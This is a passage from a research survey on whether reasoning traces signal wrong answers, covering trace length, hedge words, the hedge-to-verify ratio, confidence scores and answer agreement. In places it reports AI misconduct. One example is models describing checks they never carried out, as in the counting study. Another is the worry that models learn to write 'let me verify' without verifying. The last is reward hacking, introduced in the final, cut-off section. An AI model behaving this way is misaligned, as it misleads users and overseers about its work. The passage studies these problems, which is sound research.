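|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 4,896 | 83% |
| MATH-500 | Open | 5,251 | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Four options | 9,458 | 63% |
| AMC | Open | 10,376 | 90% |
| AIME | Open | 16,058 | 72% |

The model answers 63% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 90% of AMC questions correctly, though an output of 10,000 tokens is ordinary for both. The pooled figure is probably more realistic for a user who asks about whatever comes up in her work, since her questions are also a mixture.

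### A confidence score that mostly measures length

Software can use information that isn't visible in the trace's text, including the probability the model gave to each token. DeepConf, a popular method, turns these probabilities into a confidence value for each token and averages them over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. It scores the whole trace by its lowest average, so one long uncertain stretch is enough to produce a low score.

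Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, audited DeepConf's score on 500 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each by a small reasoning model. She compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem and left out those that hit the token limit. On the 200 competition problems, length alone had an AUROC of 0.715 and the score had 0.585. On the 300 grade-school problems, the two were about equal, at 0.636 and 0.625. After she removed the part of the score that length could predict, its AUROC was 0.486 on the competition problems and 0.520 on the grade-school problems, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

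The lowest average tends to be lower in a longer trace because token confidence drifts slowly up and down, and a longer trace gives it more time to drift low. Similarly, the coldest week of a year is usually colder than the coldest week of a single month. Mallappa tested this within single traces to rule out differences between traces. When she extended the competition traces from their first 2,048 tokens to their first 6,144, the lowest average fell by 0.74. It fell by only 0.15 when she shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which removes the slow drift.

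Braun and colleagues got a different result for DeepConf. They sorted answers into ten bands of similar length and measured each score within the bands. Length's result fell from 0.686 to 0.524, as it must when the lengths are nearly equal, but DeepConf's fell only from 0.678 to 0.660. Their models were far larger than Mallappa's, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and she warns that larger models on harder problems may behave differently. Braun and colleagues also compared answers to different questions, so DeepConf's result within the bands may partly reflect question difficulty.

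The audit shows that a technical-looking score can owe its success to length, but not that token confidence always reduces to length. There are other examples. TokUR, which needs five extra passes through the model, scored 0.696 in the tests by Braun and colleagues, one point more than counting tokens. Among answers in the same length band, its score fell to about 0.60. *UMAS* (2026), which studied systems of several cooperating models, found that length alone scored 0.663 across 20 settings, and that almost every uncertainty measure it tested was less predictive among answers of similar length.

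### When errors are rare

Even a fairly good cue raises mostly false alarms if the model is usually right. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a length threshold flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The 5% error rate is realistic, since the smaller Qwen3 model was wrong on about 4% of its MATH-500 attempts.

| | Flagged as long | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
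| Wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Right | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The threshold flags 220 answers, and only 30 of them (14%) are wrong. Of the 780 it doesn't flag, 20 (2.6%) are wrong. As a yes-or-no cue, the threshold has an AUROC of 0.70, typical of the reasoning-model results above.

A wrong answer is three times as likely to be flagged as a right one, so a flag triples the odds of an error, from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19. A flagged answer is still unlikely to be wrong, because errors are rare to begin with. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same threshold would flag 300 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and a flagged answer would have a 75% chance of being wrong.

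Even a much better cue, one that flagged 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, would flag 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be false.

Whether the weaker threshold is worth using depends on the user. A company that reviews answers in bulk would find about one error in every seven flagged answers it checked, compared with one in 20 if it picked answers at random. The threshold would save it work, provided it can accept missing 20 of the 50 errors. A person who reads one answer at a time would see a warning on more than a fifth of them, and she might reasonably start to ignore the warnings because about six out of seven would be wrong.

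Results on voting also suggest that a cue can rank answers well without improving decisions. Althoubi took a vote among each model's eight answers to a problem and used length and several other cues to give more weight to answers that looked more reliable. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark did significantly better than a plain majority vote, and the weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. Mallappa kept only the best-scoring attempts before the vote and found no consistent gain either. Hassid and colleagues did get better results by voting among the shortest attempts, but they used harder problems and larger models, where a majority vote leaves more errors to fix.

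### One trace and no comparison

A user with a single trace can't tell whether it is long unless she already knows the usual length. These tests usually provide that baseline, because they compare answers from the same model, given the same prompt and the same set of questions.

The usual trace length varies a great deal between models. On MMLU-Pro, the reasoning models Althoubi tested averaged from 3,186 to 8,111 tokens. It can also shift within a single model. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that surrounding context shortens a model's reasoning, and that models more often gave their answers the highest possible confidence when this context was present. A trace may therefore look reassuringly short because of what else was in the prompt.

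Models also differ in how the length of their reasoning relates to their confidence. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) asked nine models how confident they were, both before and after reasoning. The Anthropic models often wrote shorter reasoning on questions where their confidence was high, while several open-weight models did the opposite. Someone who learned to treat short reasoning as a sign of confidence in one model could therefore misjudge another. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a different cue, also describes trace length as inconsistent across models.

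A published rule of thumb, such as "distrust anything over 10,000 tokens", would run into the same trouble. Althoubi combined length with five other cues to estimate the probability that an answer is right, tuning the estimate on one family of models before applying it to another. The ranking of answers mostly carried over, but the probabilities did not always. An estimate tuned on Gemma-3 was off by an average of 34 percentage points on Olmo-3, compared with 10 points for one tuned on Olmo-3. A threshold depends on the probabilities being accurate as well as correctly ordered.

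The company that runs the model could do much better. It could record the lengths of thousands of traces for each type of task, check a sample of the answers, and tell the user when a trace is longer than 95% of those for similar questions. Someone who gives the same model the same routine task every day might also develop a rough sense of how long its traces usually are. For an unfamiliar question, the user could ask several times and see whether the answers agree. With the smaller Qwen3 model, agreement among eight answers had an AUROC of 0.92 on MATH-500, compared with 0.87 for length. On the other benchmarks, the figures were about 0.81 for agreement and 0.74 for length. However, a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

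## Hesitation and doubt in the wording

Phrases such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure" can look like warnings even to a user who doesn't know how long a trace usually is. But a longer trace has room for more of these hedges, so a trace with many of them may simply be long. Researchers disagree about whether hedges carry any information beyond length, and the answer depends a good deal on how they count the hedges.

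### Counting hedges

Most researchers search each trace for words on a list, but their lists differ. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, separate hedging markers ("perhaps", "maybe", "possibly", "it seems", "might", "could") from what they call thinking markers ("however", "wait", "alternatively", "hmm"), which are closer to signs of backtracking. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, counts "wait", "actually" and "hmm" as hedges, and Althoubi puts "wait" on the same list as "maybe" and "perhaps". Two papers can therefore both report on "hedging" but count largely different words.

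The bigger choice is whether to use the raw count of hedges or their density, meaning hedges per 1,000 words. A trace with 10 hedges in 2,000 words has the same density as one with 40 in 8,000. Since wrong answers tend to have longer traces, the raw count would predict errors even if the model hedged at the same rate whether it was right or wrong.

Density removes that effect but can exaggerate hesitation in short traces. A 50-word trace with a single "maybe" has a density of 20 per 1,000 words, four times that of either trace above, even though one "maybe" doesn't make a trace hesitant. Density can also depend on length. If a model starts to express doubt only after its first few thousand words, longer traces will have a higher density as well as a higher count. For this reason, some researchers also control for length statistically.

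### Doubt in wrong answers

Wang, Zhu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question from two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and compared the density of markers in right and wrong responses to the same question. Hedging markers and thinking markers were both denser in the wrong responses. Question difficulty can't explain that, and neither can wrong responses simply having more words. But a response normally contained between 5 and 30 markers, so the difference may be only a few words.

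They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the markers whether a response was right. It reached F1 scores of 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for the other. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how common positives are. If 75% of responses were right, a classifier that labeled every response right would score 0.86 without using the markers.

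*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a very different task. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, labelled what teachers said in mathematics lessons with one of six "talk moves", such as restating a student's answer or pressing a student for reasoning. The models also wrote a short explanation with each label. The researchers compared about 30,000 labels with those of trained educators and measured the wording of the explanations with LIWC, a standard tool that counts words in psychological categories.

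Tentative words such as "might" and "could", and words like "think" and "realize", were more frequent in explanations of wrong labels than of right ones. The frequency of contrast words such as "but" and "however" did not clearly differ, at 1.63 per 100 words for right labels and 1.74 for wrong ones, which is a reason to be wary of lists of error markers that include them.

These texts are after-the-fact explanations, often a single sentence, so they are only indirect evidence about traces. Counting tentative words can also mislead. To illustrate uncertainty in explanations of wrong labels, the paper quotes one in which a teacher clarifies that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. The "might" refers to the volume, and the explanation expresses no doubt about the model's label. Tentative words may be more frequent in explanations of wrong labels partly because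 teachers and students speak tentatively in exchanges that are hard to label.

A classifier trained on all the words in the explanations predicted whether a label was right with 81% accuracy, but it relied heavily on vocabulary specific to the task, such as "verbatim", which was a sign that "restating" was the correct label. It also did worse on Claude's explanations (F1 of 0.75) than on those from GPT-5 and o3 (above 0.85). Ahtisham and colleagues suspect that Claude's wrong explanations are worded more like its right ones, and that errors will become harder to spot this way as models write more fluently.

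Unlike a word list, an AI judge can take context into account. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) used one to study abduction, the search for the best explanation of some evidence, as in a medical diagnosis. They prompted eight models to write out their reasoning on 21 sets of problems. An AI model split each trace into steps, and a judge scored the steps for expressed uncertainty, backtracking and other features. The researchers then compared right and wrong traces at each relative position, from the first step to the last.

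Traces in general showed the most uncertainty and backtracking near the middle, and those that led to wrong answers showed more of both there. Salimi and colleagues conclude that doubt in mid-trace is associated more with failure than with successful self-correction. Unresolved contradictions were an earlier sign of error, since they were more common from the first steps in traces that led to wrong answers.

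The paper doesn't report the size of the gap in mid-trace doubt. The researchers looked over samples of the judge's output but did not test its accuracy systematically. They also compared traces from different problems in the same set, rather than traces of the same problem, so some of the extra doubt may reflect harder cases. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that the extra backtracking in wrong mathematics traces came near the end, so a reader can't rely on checking only one part of a trace.

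### The hedge-to-verify ratio

*SELFDOUBT* scores a reasoning trace by comparing its expressions of doubt with its expressions of checking. The idea is that a "maybe" leaves a doubt unresolved unless a check follows. Because models word doubt and checking differently, the method first builds a separate dictionary for each model.

It starts with general word lists. The researchers asked four models, five times each, to list 50 words people use when they are unsure and 50 they use when testing an answer. They kept words that appeared in at least three of the five lists from each of at least three models. This left 41 words for doubt and 48 for checking.

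The next step uses embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers kept only the ten words closest to the centre of each group. The doubt words include "possibly", "maybe", "presumably" and "seems", and the checking words include "check", "recheck", "verifying" and "prove".

To adapt the lists to a particular model, the method takes 90 of its traces and collects every phrase of one to three words that appears in at least nine of them. It doesn't need to know which answers were right. For each phrase *g*, it calculates

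Δ(*g*) = similarity to the checking words − similarity to the doubt words.

The method adds phrases that score well above zero to the model's checking dictionary and those that score well below zero to its doubt dictionary. It discards the rest.

Scoring a new trace is then simple arithmetic. If the trace contains *h* doubt phrases and *v* checking phrases, the ratio is

*h* / (*v* + 1).

Adding 1 to the denominator prevents division by zero. In the invented trace about the shop price, the only doubt word is "maybe" and there is no checking phrase, so the ratio is 1 / (0 + 1) = 1. If the model had added "let me check" and the dictionary included that phrase, the ratio would have been 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A higher ratio is a stronger warning. "Wait" might not count, because it may fall in the neutral band.

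The researchers tested the ratio on seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, which makes 21 combinations. Four of the models provided full traces. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, provided only trace summaries. The full *SELFDOUBT* score also uses the model's stated confidence. It rescales the ratio and the confidence to a common spread and adds them, with the ratio counting against the answer. These are the average AUROCs:

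| Cue | Full traces | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.674 | 0.726 | 0.696 |
| Stated confidence | 0.748 | 0.742 | 0.745 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.751 |
| Length and confidence | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.775 |
| Ratio and confidence (*SELFDOUBT*) | 0.798 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

The ratio predicts errors clearly better than length on full traces, and about as well on summaries. The full score's advantage over length plus confidence was statistically significant on full traces, but not over all 21 combinations. The full score outperformed semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Semantic entropy averaged 0.741 and used about ten times as much compute.

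Much of the ratio's success comes from traces with no doubt phrases, for which the ratio is zero. These made up about a quarter of the total, and 96.1% of their answers were right. Among traces with at least one doubt phrase, the ratio's AUROC drops to 0.698, below the 0.718 for stated confidence in the same group.

This makes hedging almost the reverse of length, because the informative traces are the ones without hedges. The paper's figures imply that the models were right about 80% of the time overall and about 75% of the time when the trace contained a hedge. Seeing a "maybe" therefore lowers the estimated chance that an answer is right by about five points, while seeing no hedges raises it by about 16.

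The size of that benefit depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Traces with no hedge | Right when no hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (summaries) | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (summaries) | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (summaries) | 0.9% | 57.1% |

Gemini produced only seven summaries without a hedge, so its 57.1% means little. It matters more that the other 99% of its summaries contained one, because a user learns almost nothing from a doubt phrase that appears in nearly every summary. Hedges therefore need a baseline after all, just as length does. Claude and Grok together accounted for 60% of the unhedged cases, so the pooled 96.1% partly reflects how accurate those two models are.

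One annotator reviewed the 54 unhedged answers marked wrong and judged only eight to be genuine mistakes. The rest involved faulty answer keys, formatting mismatches or ambiguous questions. Counting those as correct would raise the accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%. But nobody rechecked the answers with hedged traces, some of which were presumably also correct, so the uncorrected 96.1% is the figure to compare with other groups.

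The method also relies on judgment, because the researchers set the cut-offs for each model's dictionaries by hand after looking at how the phrases were distributed. When they moved all the cut-offs to between half and one and a half times the chosen values, the ratio's average AUROC varied by 12.6 points. They also warn that a model could learn to avoid hedges, or to write "let me verify" without verifying anything. Either behavior would make the score unreliable, and they did not test for it. They also did not test open-ended questions, such as competition mathematics, where length works best.

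### Length in disguise

Althoubi argues that hedge counts have no warning value beyond that of output length. He counted hedging expressions in the MATH-500 output of the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, which would make it one of the better cues in the literature. He then ranked the outputs by length and by hedge count, and predicted the hedge ranks from the length ranks. The difference between the actual and predicted ranks measures whether an output has more hedges than its length would suggest. This measure had an AUROC of 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

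He takes the same view of the "forking" tokens that Devic and colleagues counted.

The large drop in Althoubi's result shows that hedges added nothing for someone who already knew the trace's length, not that hedges are uninformative. If a model makes an early mistake, expresses doubt about the result and keeps revising, the mistake produces both the hedges and the extra length. Controlling for length then also removes the part of the hedging that came from the mistake. A user without a token counter might still find that a run of hedges is the easiest way to notice that a trace has gone on too long, but she would need to know how many hedges are normal for that model and task.

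His second test is less decisive. When he divided the count by length, the AUROC fell from 0.815 (slightly different from the figure given above) to 0.611. That is still better than chance, though Althoubi regards the signal as destroyed. The remaining signal could come from information beyond length, or from a count per unit of length that rises as outputs get longer.

He reports a length-corrected figure for only one other model, the smaller Gemma-3. The hedge count's AUROC fell from 0.467 to 0.148 after the correction, which would, oddly, make extra hedges a strong sign of a *right* answer. More likely, most of this chat model's outputs contained few hedges or none, so the hedge counts were nearly all tied and the correction ranked the outputs mainly by length, in reverse. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, and reversing it would give 0.107, not far from 0.148. If so, the figure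 is little evidence about hedging, and the case rests on one model and one benchmark.

Althoubi also combined six cues into a single predictor, and the hedge count received a weight close to zero in most models. He takes this as further evidence that length had made the hedge count redundant. But for the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, length received almost no weight either (−0.015, against −0.029 for hedging). That predictor relied mostly on agreement among repeated answers and a probe of the model's internal state, so these two cues could have made both length and hedging redundant.

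Wang's *Humans Disengage* addresses this question most directly. He reanalysed public data on six reasoning models that attempted the same problems. He measured hedges per 1,000 characters in each trace and estimated how this rate differed between right and wrong answers, controlling for trace length, problem and model. Because each model attempted each problem only once, the estimate compares different models on the same problem, after adjusting for how much each model usually hedges.

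He could do this for two tasks. H-ARC consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. Cortes consists of short questions about how things relate to each other.

| Difference in wrong traces | H-ARC | Cortes |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 1,000 characters | +0.43 (p = 0.0007) | +0.82 (p = 0.33) |
| Repeated five-word phrases | −1.6 points (p = 0.09) | +7.4 points (p < 0.0001) |

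On H-ARC, wrong traces had more hedges than right ones of the same length, so length can't account for all of the difference. The estimate for Cortes is larger but very uncertain, because each model made only five to eight errors on that task. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 fewer hedges to 2.45 more, which is compatible with no effect and also with a bigger one than on H-ARC. Wrong traces on Cortes did contain more repetition, which a list of doubt words would miss. Explicit self-corrections such as "scratch that" showed no clear link with error on either task.

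Even the H-ARC result would be hard to use. A difference of 0.43 hedges per 1,000 characters adds about nine hedges to a 20,000-character trace, and few readers would notice nine more uses of "wait" or "actually" in a text that long. The models also got about 85% of their scored H-ARC answers wrong, so a user would have good reason to distrust an answer before reading the trace.

The *SELFDOUBT* results bear on the dispute too, although the paper did not compare traces of similar length. Doubling a trace roughly doubles both its doubt phrases and its checking phrases, so their ratio should hardly change. The ratio was a better predictor than length in 10 of the 12 combinations with full traces. For Qwen3 14B on a set of varied reasoning puzzles, length had an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing, while the ratio had 0.746. A ratio that only reflected length would be very unlikely to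 do so much better. Length could still explain part of the 96.1% for unhedged traces, however, because if hedges turn up at a fairly steady rate, short traces are the most likely to have none.

Most of this evidence, and most of Hassid and colleagues' backtrack counts in traces of similar length, point against the strong version of Althoubi's claim. But his result is a good reason to distrust any raw hedge count. It comes from open-ended mathematics, where trace length already works well as a warning sign. Wording seems to add more on multiple-choice questions.

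### Doubt after the answer has settled

A hedge seems to signal that the model could still change its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested when that is true. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. At each cut, they closed the reasoning and added words that forced the model to answer immediately. This showed which answer the model would have given at that point and the probability it assigned to that answer.

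Confidence usually rose in one jump. In gpt-oss-20b's traces for MATH-500, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. After it, the model would nearly always give the same answer as at the end of the full trace.

The boundary often came early. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13–23% of its tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The models still hedged frequently after it, and they often challenged or rechecked an answer that had already settled. The probability of the final answer hardly moved during these passages, even though they look like real deliberation.

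To check this another way, the researchers altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME problems and looked at whether the answer survived:

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% of answers unchanged | 95% unchanged |
| 50% | 27% unchanged | 72% unchanged |

The comparison is a little uneven. When Scalena and colleagues altered the early numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover. When they altered the later numbers, they left the correct early working in place. Altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of answers, so the text after the boundary does have some effect. The researchers also left out traces in which reasoning made little difference to the answer, so the percentages don't describe every trace a user might see.

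In some MATH-500 traces, gpt-oss-20b did change its answer before the boundary, dropping one it had been confident in. Those traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. However, similar expressions of doubt appear before and after the boundary. Nothing in the text marks the boundary, so finding it required forcing the model to answer after every sentence.

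A late hedge could still be a warning even if it doesn't influence the answer. Scalena and colleagues tracked when an answer settled, whether or not it was correct, so their results leave open whether late doubt is more common in wrong traces. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found late backtracking in wrong mathematics traces, which suggests that it can be. The two findings are compatible because a model may keep questioning a wrong answer that it is no longer likely to change.

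## Errors that leave no sign in the trace

Readers can treat length and hedges as warning signs only if a wrong answer comes with something visibly wrong in the trace. But a trace can look sound and still end in a wrong answer, so the reader gets no warning. A trace can also reach the right answer despite a real mistake, and a reader who finds the mistake may then reject that answer.

### Right answers from faulty traces

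Checking a trace step by step is difficult because most traces are free-form prose. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using artificial word problems for which a program has a record of every quantity and what it depends on. They trained small language models from scratch on these problems, each paired with a valid worked solution.

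In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut), and each salt marsh has three more manatees than that, which makes 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, so 21 again. The question is how many organs the marsh has. A valid trace adds 21 salivary glands to 18 ilea to get the organs per manatee, then multiplies by 21 manatees. (The arithmetic wraps round at 23 to keep the numbers small, so the answer is 14.)

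Suppose the trace adds the number of *manatees* to the 18 ilea instead. That step makes no sense, but the number of manatees and the number it should have added are both 21, so the answer is still right and every equation in the trace is correct. Only a comparison with the problem reveals the mistake. The checking program therefore tests whether the trace is readable, the arithmetic is correct, and each step uses the right quantities.

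The training problems needed at most 15 operations. The researchers then tested the model on 4,096 problems at each of several levels, including some well beyond that range:

| Operations needed | Answers that were right | Right answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces that passed the format and arithmetic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 19 of 20 |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 200 of 256 |
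| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 384 of 750 |

On the hardest problems, nearly a third of the right answers had invalid traces, and just over half of those traces had no fault in their format or arithmetic. So about one in six right answers came with an invalid trace that looked fine. Most of the other invalid traces were too malformed for the program to parse, which a human reader might well notice.

Some of these right answers must be lucky, since there are only 23 possible values and a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. But luck probably doesn't explain all of them, because even if every wrong answer also had an invalid trace, 30% of the invalid traces would have ended in a right answer, twice the rate from always answering zero.

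Although the models were trained only on valid traces, the problem grew quickly once questions were longer than those in training. Trace length likewise becomes a weaker sign of error on unfamiliar tasks. The models had 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in commercial models, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from them to frontier systems.

Larger models also make mistakes that don't affect the answer. In traces from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that more than 80% of erroneous steps went unused. Of these, 40% went unused because the model switched to another strategy and 33% because it checked and corrected the step. A reader who spots a mistake halfway through a trace therefore needs to check whether later steps depend on it. The proportion of errors that go unused varies by model and task, and was far lower in gpt-oss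 traces on AIME problems.

Other slips stay uncorrected. *EngTrace* (2025) tested models on engineering problems and checked the working in their responses. In the worst case, 23.2% of a model's right answers contained a calculation whose result didn't follow from its own numbers, so someone who rejected every answer with an arithmetic slip would reject those right answers too. The check was automatic, but an expert who ruled on 189 of the flagged calculations confirmed 171.

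### Traces that belong to another problem

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately bad traces. In one version, they paired each problem with the trace of a different, unrelated problem. In others, they scrambled the text of the first 10%, 30% or more of each trace's sentences into an unreadable block. None of the resulting models ever wrote a valid trace. This is how often their answers were right:

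| Training traces | Familiar problems (up to 15 operations) | 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None (answer only) | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

The model trained on mismatched traces answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, although its traces were unrelated to the problems. The model trained to answer without a trace got 88%, so the 82% is not very surprising. The familiar set contains many short problems, which these models can solve without working. The mismatched model did not use its traces to reach its answers, and its accuracy fell to 30% on problems with eleven operations. When a model can answer a question without any working, the quality of its trace may be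 very weak evidence about the answer.

A trace can be useful to the model without being a reliable guide for the reader. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained with 30% of the trace sentences scrambled scored 75%, while the model with no trace scored 25%. The scrambled text was clearly helping, even though none of it would pass as a derivation.

### Wrong answers from traces that look sound

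Errors with no visible sign are more worrying for a user than false alarms. *EngTrace* has some evidence of such errors. It lists the intermediate quantities that a correct solution must reach. For four of its models, up to 25% of the solutions with wrong answers reached every one of these quantities, and for Claude Sonnet 5, most did. A reader who checked only for these quantities would have approved those solutions.

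Even on a very simple task, the visible working can have little to do with a wrong answer. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in a string, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between. Each model counted reliably up to some length and then failed abruptly, at a median of 50 items. Among 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, turning it on used a median of 224 times as many tokens but did not change the median counting limit.

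The researchers then used an AI model to help classify the visible reasoning behind 697 wrong answers. In 434 of them (62%), the answer could not be derived from that reasoning. Some traces broke off early or contradicted the answer. Others described a method without carrying it out, or gave a number before any counting and then confirmed it. One model gave the wrong count for a string of 37 items and wrote "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count" without showing any counting.

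Not all of these failures are hidden from a user. Of the 697 traces, 140 kept rechecking until they ran out of tokens, and in another 55 cases the answer never reached the final response. Anyone would notice that. The more deceptive failures look like work:

- In 247 traces, the model wrote out its own copy of the sequence, or a numbered list, and counted that instead of the original. About half of these stopped at a round number.
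- In 95, it grouped the items and counted most of them correctly, but got the size of the last group wrong.
- In 57, it settled on a number first, and every later "check" agreed with it.
- In 47, it described checks that it never carried out.

A reader would have to count the items herself to catch a wrong last group. She might not notice that the checks were never done, because readers often miss omissions.

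Missing work isn't a dependable sign of error either. Dai and Fan examined 80 correct answers for strings beyond the model's usual limit, and 30 of the traces contained no completed count. One model stopped counting at 93, wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", and was right. Below the limit, correct answers often had short traces that looked the same as those for wrong answers on strings a few dozen items longer.

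The 62% figure should not be applied to ordinary questions. Counting identical items is unusual because a note such as "50 so far" can't be tied to a place in the string. Three of the models did much better on tasks where they could write down a running value and find their place again. Some providers also supplied only a summary of the trace, so a count that seems to be missing may have been in the hidden text.

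### When a second attempt repeats the mistake

If a trace gives no warning, asking again can still expose an error, but only if wrong attempts tend to disagree with one another. Althoubi measured this with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a problem has *n* wrong answers, and *nₐ* of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the index is

*C* = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

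with the sum running over all the different wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is 14 and a model makes eight attempts, two of them right. The six wrong answers form 15 pairs:

| Eight attempts | Matching pairs of wrong answers | Collision index | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 12, 15, 18, 20, 31, 40 | 0 of 15 | 0 | 14 (right) |
| 14, 14, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 20 | 6 of 15 | 0.4 | 12 (wrong) |

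The model is equally inaccurate in both rows. In the first, the scattered answers are an obvious warning, and the most common answer is still correct. In the second, half the attempts give 12, so a user who asked two or three times could easily get the same wrong number each time.

The index was higher with reasoning on than off for both Qwen3 models on all five benchmarks, and the median increase across these ten comparisons was 0.133. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so the index would be 0.33 if the three wrong options were equally popular.

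Reasoning also reduces the number of errors, so the index might be higher only because the problems a model still gets wrong are those with one very tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. Several of the individual differences could be chance, and both models come from one family, so the evidence is mainly that the pattern is consistent.

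A second matching answer is therefore somewhat less reassuring from a reasoning model, because asking again is less likely to expose an error. Agreement is still informative. With the smaller Qwen3 model on MATH-500, agreement among eight answers had an AUROC of 0.918 with reasoning on and 0.952 with it off. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on. Across all ten comparisons, the share of problems they got wrong on most attempts fell from an average of 37% to 14%.

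### Confidence that ignores the trace

A confidence score might catch an error that the trace doesn't reveal, but reasoning can distort the score too. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) examined the probability that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, give to the words of their final answers. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 inches. The probability of that wrong answer rose sharply as the trace converged on it, and ended higher than when the same model answered without reasoning.

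By the time the model writes its answer, the trace already contains the conclusion, an effect called implicit answer conditioning. After "so the length is 3 inches", the answer "3" is very predictable, even if the model misread the picture. The answer's probability therefore mostly measures whether the answer fits the trace.

As a result, scores based on this probability got worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even on tasks where reasoning made the model more accurate. The effect was stronger in a model trained to reason than in one only prompted to. Agreement among ten sampled answers held up well, so asking repeatedly still looks like the better check, despite the collisions.

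Althoubi's results may show the same effect in text-only models. In his six-cue predictor, a higher answer probability raised the score of the smaller Qwen3 model's answer with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. This evidence is weak because a cue's weight in a combined score also depends on the other cues, and the larger model did not show the same reversal.

The confidence a model states in words can also fail to reflect doubts expressed in its trace. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two small vision-language models, one of them further trained to state its confidence more accurately. They located every "wait", "let me recheck" or similar phrase in the traces and measured the model's confidence just before it and at the end of the next sentence. Confidence should have dropped if it reflected the doubt, but it changed by 0.02 or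 less in 78.5% of cases for the ordinary model and 49.0% for the specially trained one, and showed no general tendency to fall in either. In one case, the ordinary model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and stated its confidence as 9 out of 10.

The researchers also blocked the models' access to the trace before asking for a rating. Blocking part of the trace lowered confidence slightly, but blocking all of it brought it back up.

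So a high rating is not a good reason to dismiss hesitation in the trace. If ratings from text-only models also depend little on the trace, the trace could add information that the rating lacks. This may help explain why Devic and colleagues got better predictions by adding trace length to stated confidence.

### How training changes the sign

All of these cues depend on the model's training, which can change them without making the answers more reliable. ShorterBetter, for instance, made traces much shorter but hardly changed accuracy. Training can also change what a trace reveals.

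Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that just returns the answers its tests expect. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning.

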